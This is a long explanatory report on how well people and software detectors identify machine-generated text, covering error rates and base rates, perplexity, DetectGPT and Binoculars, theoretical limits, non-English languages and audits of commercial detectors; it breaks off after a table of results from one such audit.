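# How reliably people and detectors identify machine-generated text across languages

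## What machine-generated text is and how errors in spotting it are counted

Machine-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced. A language model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT generate text this way, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the process formally. Unless the model's provider has built a hidden statistical pattern into the output, the text contains no record of its origin, and anyone who wants to know where it came from has to guess from the words. A detector is software that makes this guess and returns a score or a verdict for a finished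 text.

Teachers want to know whether a machine wrote a text because a homework paragraph used to be evidence of what a student had understood. According to Fortune (2026), a paragraph on the theme of a short story can now look organised and accurate while leaving the teacher unsure whether the student understood the story. Editors worry about the volume of submissions. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received roughly 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when its editor temporarily closed the submission portal, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). Platforms worry about invented product reviews, and election bodies about campaigns in which one person with a model can pass for thousands of voters. These uses need different levels of reliability. Ghosal and colleagues point out that even a limited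 detector makes it harder to mislead consumers, while only a strong one would stop a targeted fake-news campaign by people trying to evade it.

### One paragraph, five histories

Suppose a teacher asks for a paragraph on the theme of Maupassant's "The Necklace", in which a woman borrows a necklace, loses it and spends ten years paying for the replacement. A student whose first language is Spanish hands in a paragraph that includes the sentence "The story shows that pride costs more than the necklace."

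The student could have produced the same sentence in several ways. She may have written the whole paragraph herself, or pasted the assignment into a chatbot and handed in the reply. She may have written "The story show that pride cost more than the necklace" and asked a model to correct her English, which makes the result AI-polished. She may have written "El cuento muestra que el orgullo cuesta más que el collar" and asked a model for an English version, which makes it AI-translated. Or she may have written the first two sentences of the paragraph and let a model write the rest, including this sentence.

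"Who wrote it?" is easy to answer if she worked alone or the chatbot did everything. It is harder to answer for polished, translated or continued text, which is mixed, meaning that a person and a model both contributed to the wording. Nearly every word of the polished paragraph is hers. In the translated one, she chose all the claims and their order but none of the English words. In the continued one, she wrote some sentences alone and had no part in the others. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detection, Schnell (2026) distinguishes where the ideas came from, who structured the piece, who worded it, who revised it, and how much the result owes to the help. A school that wants to know whether she understood Maupassant cares about where the ideas came from, while a school testing her English cares about the wording and would be right to treat the translation quite differently.

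Institutions draw the line in different places. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, the rules of Amazon's self-publishing service, require authors to declare "AI-generated" content but not "AI-assisted" content. Text that an author wrote and an AI tool then refined counts as assisted. A translation by an AI tool counts as generated, and so does text that a tool created, even if the author then heavily rewrote it. Under these rules, the student could publish her polished paragraph without declaring it but would have to declare the translated one, even though the two are identical.

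Researchers also need categories, because they have to label the texts they use to train and test detectors. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four levels: human, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI. They attribute the content of a lightly polished text to the person, and suggest that when a model has reorganised a text, the person could be credited with the content and the model with the structure. Studies can still label similar texts differently. To make their "fully AI" samples, Zhao and colleagues gave a model a brief opening from a human document and had it write the rest. Ozaman (2026) used a very similar method in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a test of detectors on Kazakh, but classifies a passage as mixed authorship if it keeps the 50 or so human words at the start. *Unibuc* (2026) lists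 the categories of a 2025 detection contest, which also cover texts that a machine wrote first, such as a machine draft that a person later edited.

Another option is to stop using a single label for each document. *HACo-Det* (2025) assigns authorship word by word. This suits the continued paragraph, where authorship changes at a definite point. It seems less helpful for the translated one, because it would attribute every word to the model and ignore the student's contribution.

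In Schnell's formulation, *Z* is the full history of a document and *X* is the finished text. Whoever builds a test collection applies a rule *g* that reduces the history to a label, *Y* = *g*(*Z*), and the detector's task is to infer *Y* from *X*. A detector can do this very well and still be useless to a teacher whose own rule differs from *g*. Even if a paragraph resembles machine text, the resemblance does not establish that it came from a machine, that a particular student used one, or that she broke a rule by doing so. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

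### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector gives each text a score and labels the text machine-written if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Counting the detector's errors doesn't require knowing how it arrives at the score.

A detector can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly calls machine-written. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly calls machine-written; the rest are misses. Statisticians call the detection rate sensitivity, and call one minus the false positive rate specificity. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flags every text has a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

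With a higher threshold, a detector flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones. For example, a detector might score three machine-written essays at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three human-written essays at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If it flags every essay scoring above 0.5, it catches all three machine essays but also flags one human essay. If the threshold is 0.75, it flags no human essays but misses one machine essay. No threshold classifies all six correctly, because the human essay at 0.7 scores higher than the machine essay at 0.6.

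The usual measure that does not depend on a threshold is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. The six essays make nine pairs of one machine and one human essay, and the machine essay scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every machine text scores higher than every human text.

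But AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks texts, and a school acts on whether each text is flagged. Adding 0.3 to all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but a threshold of 0.5 then flags every honest student except the one whose new score is exactly 0.5. In practice, one of Ozaman's detectors had an AUROC of 0.998 on Kazakh and still flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold.

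These definitions are harder to apply to mixed text. If the detector flags the student's polished paragraph, that is a false positive if the rules allow polishing and a correct detection if they don't. Some commercial detectors can also return "mixed" instead of "human" or "AI", and their false positive rate then depends on whether "mixed" counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this for two such detectors.

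A score that looks like a percentage is also hard to interpret. An instructor who reads "98% AI-generated" will probably take it as a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. Schnell notes that it might instead be the estimated fraction of sentences that look machine-like, a percentile in some reference collection, or a raw model score converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Even a true probability would depend on how common machine-written essays were in the collection the vendor used to tune the detector.

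### What happens to 10,000 essays

The base rate is the share of machine-written texts among all those being checked. A teacher needs it, as well as the error rates, to work out how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a machine.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 (5%) are machine-written and 9,500 are human-written. A detector with a 90% detection rate flags 450 of the machine-written essays and misses 50. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 95 of the human-written essays, so 95 of its 545 flags, or 17%, are wrong. If its false positive rate is 10% instead, it flags 950 human-written essays along with the same 450 machine-written ones, so 950 of its 1,400 flags, or 68%, are wrong.

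In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that hit honest writers is

(1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*].

The same detection rate of 90% gives very different results as *b* and *f* vary:

| Base rate | False flags as a share of all flags, 1% false positive rate | The same, 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 92% |
| 5% | 17% | 68% |
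| 12% | 8% | 45% |
| 25% | 3% | 25% |
| 50% | 1% | 10% |

When machine text is rare, improving the detection rate hardly reduces the share of flags that fall on honest writers. At a base rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught every machine essay would still have 16% of its flags wrong, against 17% before. Halving the false positive rate brings the share down to about 10%. A school should therefore ask first about the false positive rate and how precisely it is known. Ozaman sets thresholds for a false positive rate of 1% using 391 human passages, and calculates that the true rate could lie between 0.4% and 2.6% with a sample that size. In the example above, the share of wrong flags would be 8% at the lower rate and 35% at the higher.

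The base rate is uncertain and depends on what counts as machine-written. HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), from a British higher-education think tank, found that 12% of students put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024, while 94% used generative AI to help with such work in some way. The Decoder reports from the same survey that 25% generate text and edit it before submitting. These are shares of students, and a student who used AI once counts the same as one who uses it every week, so the share of essays could be much lower.

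A claim of "99% accurate" doesn't show which errors a detector makes or how often its accusations are false. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, for human and machine texts together, so it depends on the proportion of each. If 1% of essays are machine-written, a program that calls every essay human is 99% accurate but detects none of the machine-written ones. In the worked example, the detector with the 1% false positive rate gets 9,855 of 10,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 98.6%, yet about one in six of its accusations is false.

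In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its detector as "98 percent" accurate. The announcement put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, and an official said that it did no better than a coin toss. But the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a legal analysis of the settlement, describes the 53% as the share of non-academic AI text that the detector classified correctly, which is a detection rate. Whether the detector does better than a coin toss also depends on its false positive rate, which neither document gives. A detector that flags 53% of machine text and 1% of human text is much better than a coin toss, while one that flags 53% of both gives no information about whether a text is machine-generated.

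### Where a reliability figure stops holding

Workado's detector also shows why no single pair of error rates describes a detector's performance on all texts. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. Schnell argues that a validation result applies to an algorithm *together with* the process that produced the test texts. A schoolchild's exam answer and a novelist's fifteenth draft don't come from the same distribution of human prose, and machine prose varies with the model, its version, the prompt and the settings. A detector may separate one human population's writing from one model's output almost perfectly, but that result is little evidence of how well it would separate pairs that nobody has tested.

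Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, offers its AI report in only seven languages. It also requires at least 300 words of prose, so the paragraph on "The Necklace" would probably get no report. Part of the reason for a minimum length is that a few sentences may not hold enough evidence for any detector. Extra words can only help the best possible detector, since a longer text contains everything a shorter one does. Error rates can also differ between writers, and an average false positive rate of 1% across a whole university can hide a much higher rate among students writing in their second language.

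An error rate measured in 2023 applies to the models and writers of 2023. Machine-generated text changes as companies replace their models and people change how they prompt them. Human writing may change too, as people who often read machine-generated text start to write more like it or try to write less like it.

The other reason is how false positives are measured. Testers need texts that they know people wrote, and this has been hard to establish since ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. Ozaman therefore used only human passages that existed before that day. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) also tested texts from 2023 to 2025, but reports the results as "flag rates" because some of those writers may have had unrecorded help. But many detectors score a passage by how well a language model can predict it, and Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University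 of Pennsylvania, told NPR that models tend to predict text from their training data unusually well. A published page from 2019 may therefore look more machine-like than a new essay of the same kind. So a false positive rate measured on old published pages could be too high for this year's homework, or too low if students' writing has since become more like the models'.

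## How detectors tell machine text from human text

Detectors that see only the finished text work in one of two ways. A zero-shot detector runs the text through an existing language model, computes a statistic from the model's probabilities and compares it with a threshold. A trained classifier learns the differences between human and machine text from thousands of labelled examples and uses them to classify new texts. The zero-shot approach needs no labelled machine text, but someone still has to choose the threshold, usually by testing it on texts known to be written by people.

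### Perplexity and its repairs

A language model can compute probabilities for words it did not write. Given the student's paragraph on "The Necklace", it returns the probability of each token in view of the tokens before it. Machine text tends to consist of high-probability tokens, since a model produced it by drawing from lists of this kind. Perplexity condenses the probabilities into one number:

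PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *p* is the probability the model gives each token, and the sum runs over all the tokens. As an invented example, suppose a model gives the four words "she lost the necklace" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely words at every step. For "pride invoiced her youth", the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.05, which gives a perplexity of about 15. Low perplexity suggests machine text, so a detector flags texts below its threshold, or flips the sign so that a higher score means more machine-like.

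Raw probability is an imperfect signal because some positions in a sentence allow more plausible words than others. *Glimpse* (2024), a method for computing such statistics with commercial models that reveal only part of their probabilities, gives an example in which the candidates after "President" are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. After "she walked into the", the most likely word might have a probability of only 0.05. A machine that picks the top candidate both times gets a good score for the first word and a poor score for the second, even though both have a *rank* of 1 in the model's list. When ranks are averaged, one rare surname at rank 20,000 outweighs a page of words ranked 1 or 2, so detectors average the logarithm of the rank instead. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared these statistics on news articles and the output of five open models.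 Log-rank did best (AUROC 0.87), followed by average log-probability (0.83) and average rank (0.76).

Neither statistic accounts for the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If somebody asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the reply is unsurprising given the request. But the detector receives only the reply, where the unusual pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" raises the perplexity and makes the text look human.

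DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself, which share its odd topic. The procedure has three steps:

1. A second model blanks out two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and fills the gaps with its own choices. It does this about 100 times.
2. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. The detector subtracts the rewrites' average from the original's value, divides by their spread, and flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

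Another test makes small changes to a passage and measures how they affect the probability a scoring model assigns to it. For example, "The story shows that pride costs more than the necklace" might become "The story suggests that pride costs more than any necklace". If the scoring model wrote the original, most changes lower the probability, because the original sits near a local peak. If a person wrote it, a change is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. Mitchell and colleagues show that the average drop approximates the curvature of the probability function around the passage, hence the name "probability curvature". On the news articles, the AUROC rose to 0.97.

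DetectGPT doesn't entirely remove the effect of the topic. Hans and colleagues ran it on a GPT-4 passage about a capybara, which scored 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17 and was therefore classified as human-written. DetectGPT also works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, and a teacher usually doesn't know which model that was. It is also slow because the scoring model has to process each rewrite of the text separately.

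*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does without DetectGPT's rewrites. At each position in the passage, it compares the log probability of the actual word with the average for the words the model could have produced there. Suppose the model gives four candidate words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. In base-2 logarithms these are −1, −2, −3 and −3, and their average, weighted by probability, is −1.75. The first word is therefore 0.75 above the average, and the last is 1.25 below it. The detector adds up these differences across the passage and divides by their expected spread. In tests with news text, human passages clustered around 0 and machine passages around 3. The method needs only one pass through the model, which cut the computing time in one comparison from about 22 hours to 4 minutes. Even with a substitute scoring model, Fast-DetectGPT did better on average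 than DetectGPT did with the model that wrote the text.

A word drawn at random from the scoring model's own distribution would score zero on average. The method therefore depends on generators favouring likely words more than that distribution does. Many do, because common settings exclude the least likely words, and Mitchell and colleagues found that such settings make machine text slightly easier to detect.

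Binoculars, the detector Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related models to estimate how surprising a text on this topic *should* be. The numerator of its score is the ordinary log-perplexity. The denominator, which they call cross-perplexity, measures how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other, averaged over all positions:

*B* = log PPL / log X-PPL

The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average even for human text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies an expected value of about 3.0 based on the two models' predictions. Human texts average around 1, and the detector correctly classified the passage as machine-written because its score was below the threshold of 0.901. Binoculars still misclassifies some famous texts that models have largely memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 such texts that Hans and colleagues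 tried scored below the threshold.

The choice of statistic and threshold greatly affects how often a detector flags human writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors, as their developers released them, on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 by people writing in English as a second language. Log-rank flagged 100% of these human texts, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%. A rate of 100% mostly means that the supplied threshold was wrong for this kind of writing, and a rate of zero does not show how much machine text a detector would catch. Still, a school that relied on the default settings could have flagged all of these authors or none of them, depending on which detector it used.

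Researchers still usually compare new methods with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. *SPADE* (2026) runs both with newer scoring models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 series. More recent statistics also compare each text with a baseline of its own. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), for instance, measures how a text's perplexity changes when the program shuffles its words or sentences.

### Learning from labelled examples

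A trained classifier usually starts from an encoder, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and turns it into a list of numbers. The encoder has already been trained on a large body of ordinary text, typically by filling in missing words. XLM-R and mDeBERTa, two encoders common in detection research, were trained on text in many languages. To turn an encoder into a detector, a researcher adds a small layer that converts the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researcher then feeds in a labelled passage, measures how far the score is from the label, and adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over all the labelled passages is called fine-tuning. Ozaman went through the Kazakh training passages twice, used at most the first 512 tokens of each, and averaged the scores of three separately trained copies.

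Larger, general-purpose language models can also be fine-tuned as detectors. *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025) fine-tuned several, and the largest, with 9 billion parameters, gave the best results. A model about a sixth of that size also did well and takes much less computation to run.

A classifier learns to use any differences that reduce its error, without being told which ones to use. Bradley Emi of Pangram, which sells a detector, gives an example in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (2025). When Pangram first added Wikipedia articles to its training data, the human articles came from a collection that had garbled the phonetic spelling of names. The model learned to rely on the formatting of the name. It did very well on test articles from the same collection and badly on articles that staff had gathered by hand.

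Ozaman removed markdown, unusual quotation marks, titles and similar clues from both classes before training to keep classifiers from relying on them. Even so, a simple formula based on 23 surface features, such as the variation in sentence length and the frequency of digits, reached an AUROC of 0.979. Ozaman points out that the human passages were excerpts from published pages while the machine passages were complete compositions, so the classifiers probably learned partly to tell excerpts from whole pieces.

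Commercial developers put much of their effort into the human texts that their own detectors misclassify. Emi describes how Pangram does this, using a method called hard negative mining. Most documents are easy to classify, so a model that has learned the basic patterns reaches around 99% accuracy. To improve on that, Pangram searches very large collections for human documents that read like model output. A language model then writes a "synthetic mirror" of each one, with nearly the same topic and style, and Pangram trains the detector on these hard cases so that it can't rely on topic or style to tell them apart. Training also penalizes errors on human documents much more heavily than errors on machine documents, which makes the detector less likely to flag a text as machine-generated. The company then uses millions of documents to set the threshold for flagging, and it reports a false positive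 rate of about 1 in 10,000.

A classifier may therefore be useless on a genre or generator unlike those in its training data, whereas a zero-shot statistic applies, at least in principle, to any text the scoring model can process. In *DetectRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 detectors in eight languages and found that fine-tuned encoders beat the statistical methods overall. But they note that these encoders also depend on large training sets and tend to overfit, that is, to learn peculiarities of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

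### Why short texts are harder

Zero-shot statistics are averages over a text's tokens, so they are noisier for short texts. Suppose that the surprise per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) averages 3.0 in human text and 2.5 in machine text, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both, and that a detector flags texts with an average below 2.7. If tokens were independent, the average over 400 of them would have a standard error of 0.125, and the detector would flag about 1% of human texts and catch 95% of machine texts. Over 25 tokens, the standard error would be 0.5. With the same averages and threshold, the detector would then flag 27% of human texts and catch only 66% of machine texts.

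In practice, detectors mostly become more accurate as texts get longer. Bao and colleagues cut stories to different lengths and found that Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy rose steadily with length, but DetectGPT's accuracy on GPT-4 stories rose only up to 90 words and then fell. Mitchell and colleagues had already seen DetectGPT's accuracy drop on long passages. DetectGPT removes parts of a text and uses a model to fill the gaps, and they suggest that this model works less well when there are too many gaps.

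Short texts give a classifier less evidence, and it can also learn a bias against them. In Ozaman's training data, 18.5% of machine passages but only 0.5% of human ones had fewer than 120 words, which made shortness a sign of machine text. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, the mDeBERTa classifier's false positive rate at its default threshold rose from 7.6% to 24.4%. A short answer that a student wrote without AI would also be at risk of being flagged.

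Developers can balance the lengths of texts in the training data or use a separate threshold for each range of lengths, an approach that *NormDetect* (2026) describes among earlier methods. A stricter threshold for short texts wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more machine text. Emi recommends against checking single sentences, bullet points or very formulaic writing. Pangram's false positive rate was 0.23% on recipes and 0.004% on academic essays, a difference Emi attributes to recipes being short, written in fragments and less common online.

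### Must detection fail as models improve?

If a model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could work. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) expressed this idea as a bound based on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine texts. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It equals the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate that any detector could achieve.

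Suppose only three sentences exist. People write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a machine with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the total variation distance (TV), which is half their sum, is 0.2. The best a detector can do is flag the third sentence, which catches 40% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a gap of 20 percentage points.

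Since the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and can't exceed 1, the area under the best possible curve is limited too:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.68. This is only an upper bound, and the best detector in the three-sentence world gets 0.63. If a school tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

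The bound is a theorem and holds for any two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on total variation (TV) distance shrinking as models get better. Sadasivan and colleagues call this premise intuitive but hard to verify, since nobody can measure TV for real prose directly. In one experiment, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In another, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. However, this grouping discards almost everything a detector would use, and it can make two distributions look closer than they are, but never further apart.

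*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and treats detection as temporary, because developers train models to match human text. Mitchell and colleagues had reason to doubt this in 2023. DetectGPT still worked on the largest models they could test, so the distance between machine and human text may not closely follow a model's capability. They also note that developers no longer train models only to imitate human text, but also adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers. A chatbot can get better at answering questions without writing more like a typical person.

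The bound also gives a minimum TV for any AUROC. Ozaman's fine-tuned encoders reached an AUROC of 0.998, which requires a TV of at least about 0.94. The human and machine passages in that collection were therefore very far apart, even if part of the distance came from comparing excerpts with whole pieces. The premise that the two distributions are close seems more plausible when people try to evade detection by paraphrasing the output or training a model to imitate one particular writer. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem applies to the resulting pair of distributions as well.

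The reply came a month later from Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accept the bound but point out that a detector may have more than one text to work with. In the three-sentence world, suppose that the same unknown author supplies two sentences, chosen independently. The distance between the distributions of *pairs* is 0.28, and the ceiling on AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.74. As the number of samples grows, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast, however small it was to begin with, provided it wasn't zero. If the distance for a single sample is δ, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε is of the order of

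(1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε))

so halving the distance quadruples the amount of text needed. For δ = 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.95 the expression comes to about 300, up to a constant that the theorem leaves open. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

The two results are compatible, as Schnell also says. TV depends on the unit of text, and it can be small for sentences and large for essays. The two papers differ in how much evidence they assume a detector has. Sadasivan and colleagues fix the unit and let the model improve, while Chakraborty and colleagues fix the model and add text. Chakraborty and colleagues' basic theorem requires every sample to be independent and to come from the same source. That fits their example of a social media account with hundreds of posts, if either a person or a program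 wrote all of them. It fits a single student essay less well, because the sentences share a topic and a style, so 25 of them carry less evidence than 25 independent samples would. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version for dependent text, which requires more text the more strongly the pieces depend on each other. An essay that a student began and a chatbot finished doesn't meet the basic theorem's same-source requirement.

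Both papers also consider only one distribution of human writing at a time. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that a school faces many kinds of writer and doesn't know in advance which kind wrote the essay. This objection weakens the reply more than it weakens the bound. A student's natural style may be closer to the machine's than to that of the average student in the reference data. A detector that compares her writing with only those two references will tend to label it machine-generated, and will become more confident in that wrong answer as it gets more of her writing.

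### What changes when the language changes

Perplexity depends on the scoring model as much as on the text. A model trained on little Kazakh assigns low probabilities to almost any Kazakh sentence, so its scores no longer separate human from machine text. In languages that were rare in the training data of its Falcon scoring models, Binoculars seldom flagged human text but missed much of the machine text. Hans and colleagues suspected that a pair of models stronger in those languages would do better. Ozaman's results support them, since the same Binoculars ratio had an AUROC of 0.931 on Kazakh with one scoring pair and 0.509, about chance, with another. Training one scoring model further on Kazakh also raised its AUROC with Fast-DetectGPT from 0.808 to 0.849, but a larger multilingual model did better still. Bao and colleagues doubt that any single model can cover every language, and *VietBinoculars*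 (2025) accordingly adapts the two-model ratio to Vietnamese. DetectGPT also needs a rewriting model that works well in the language.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects detection. It keeps common strings whole and splits rare ones, so a word in a language that was rare in its training data can end up in many pieces. A word with a probability of about 0.01 has a perplexity of about 100 as a single token. If the tokenizer cuts it into four pieces with probabilities 0.02, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the whole word is just as improbable, but the perplexity per token is only about 3 because the first piece makes the rest easy to predict. A threshold set on a language with whole-word tokens would make such text look machine-written. Binoculars partly corrects for this because the denominator of its score also falls. Splitting words also reduces how much text a detector can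 read. At three tokens per word, a detector limited to 512 tokens can read only about 170 words, and detectors perform worst on short texts.

Fragmented words also make the scores less stable. According to *Luminol-AIDetect*, this is why Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT do much worse in Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic script, and in languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. *NormDetect* notes that any edit that changes the tokens changes the score. Ordinary Kazakh text, for example, often contains Latin letters that look identical to Cyrillic ones, and each can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

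A trained classifier needs an encoder pretrained on text in the target language, and labelled examples in that language or related ones. Mitchell and colleagues tested classifiers that OpenAI had trained on English, which matched DetectGPT on English news but failed completely on German. A multilingual encoder can transfer some of what it learns from one language to another. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, classifiers built on such encoders lost more accuracy than the statistical methods did when the training examples didn't include the test language, but they remained much more accurate.

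A new language can also shift all the scores upwards. As with the six essays scored earlier, the ranking stays the same, but the old threshold flags too many human texts. Resetting the threshold fixes this, using human texts in that language, ideally of the same genre and length as the texts being tested. That requires a few hundred passages that people demonstrably wrote without a model, which are harder to find in Kazakh than in English. A new threshold doesn't help if human and machine scores overlap completely, because one that flags 1% of human texts will then flag about 1% of machine texts too. Ozaman's weakest scoring pair came close to this, catching 1.3% of machine texts.

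## How accurate detectors are on English

Detectors should do best on English, because developers have more training text in English than in any other language. But in 2023 they did badly even on English. That year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 12 free and two commercial tools in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. None reached 80% accuracy, and false positive rates ran as high as 50%. OpenAI released its own detectors, then withdrew them as evidence of their errors and bias emerged. Fortune (2023) reported that the writer Janelle Shane ran part of her own book through two detectors, and one rated it "very likely to be AI-written".

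Recent papers still repeat that verdict. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (November 2026), a paper on AI policy in education, relies on the 14-tool test when it calls detection unreliable. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) repeats the phrase "neither accurate nor reliable". The phrase describes the tools of 2023 and many current ones, but it no longer applies to the best commercial detectors when a text was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. It still partly applies to mixed text and to machine text that someone has disguised.

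### Fixing the false positive rate first

An audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025), *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, made the change visible. They considered earlier independent tests out of date because those covered tools built on old techniques. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one on the same topic and of about the same length. Three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open one, a classifier OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output, then scored all the passages.

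A score of 0.5 means something different on each detector's scale, so comparing detectors at the same threshold is misleading. Jabarian and Imas propose starting from a "policy cap" instead. The user decides what false positive rate is tolerable, say 0.5%. For each detector, the tester then finds the lowest threshold at which it flags no more than that share of the human passages, and counts the machine passages that score below it. Every detector has the same allowance of false accusations, and the comparison is about what it catches within that allowance. The share of machine passages missed, from the easiest to the hardest of the four models, was:

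| Detector | 0.5% cap | 1% cap | 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Open classifier | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives and still caught nearly all machine text. GPTZero missed 100% of machine text under that cap, mostly because its scores bunch together. It flagged 14 human passages (0.7%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those 14 must have scored close to the maximum. The cap allows only nine, so the threshold has to rise above all 14, and no machine passage scores that high. With a 1% cap, which allows 19, GPTZero missed at most 3%.

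GPTZero objected that the audit had used the wrong output, an average of sentence scores instead of the probability for the whole document. The company ran the same texts through its December 2025 version and reported one false positive and a detection rate of 99.3%, against one false positive and 98.9% for Pangram. These are a vendor's own figures for a later version of its product, so they aren't enough to establish which detector is better. But they support the view that the 100% miss rate came from the scoring method rather than an inability to tell the texts apart.

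The open classifier flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-generated at a threshold of 0.5. Jabarian and Imas also tested each detector at the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre. At those thresholds, the open classifier still flagged 31% of the human Amazon reviews and 78% of the human news articles. It was trained to recognise GPT-2, a model from 2019, so its poor results are weak evidence about open detectors trained on newer text.

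Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to count errors, which makes all four detectors look more accurate than they would in practice. A university has to set its threshold on old essays and apply it to new ones. The sample was also too small to test the strictest cap they tried, a false positive rate of 0.01%, which would allow only a fifth of an error in 1,992 passages. Pangram's threshold let through one false positive, or 0.05%. Length also mattered. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts in a genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%.

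### Newer models and imitated style

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial detectors at their default settings against newer models. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine texts. For 297 passages, the model got a plain request of a few words, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. For another 297, it had to imitate the style of one of the 99 authors.

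| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific imitations missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

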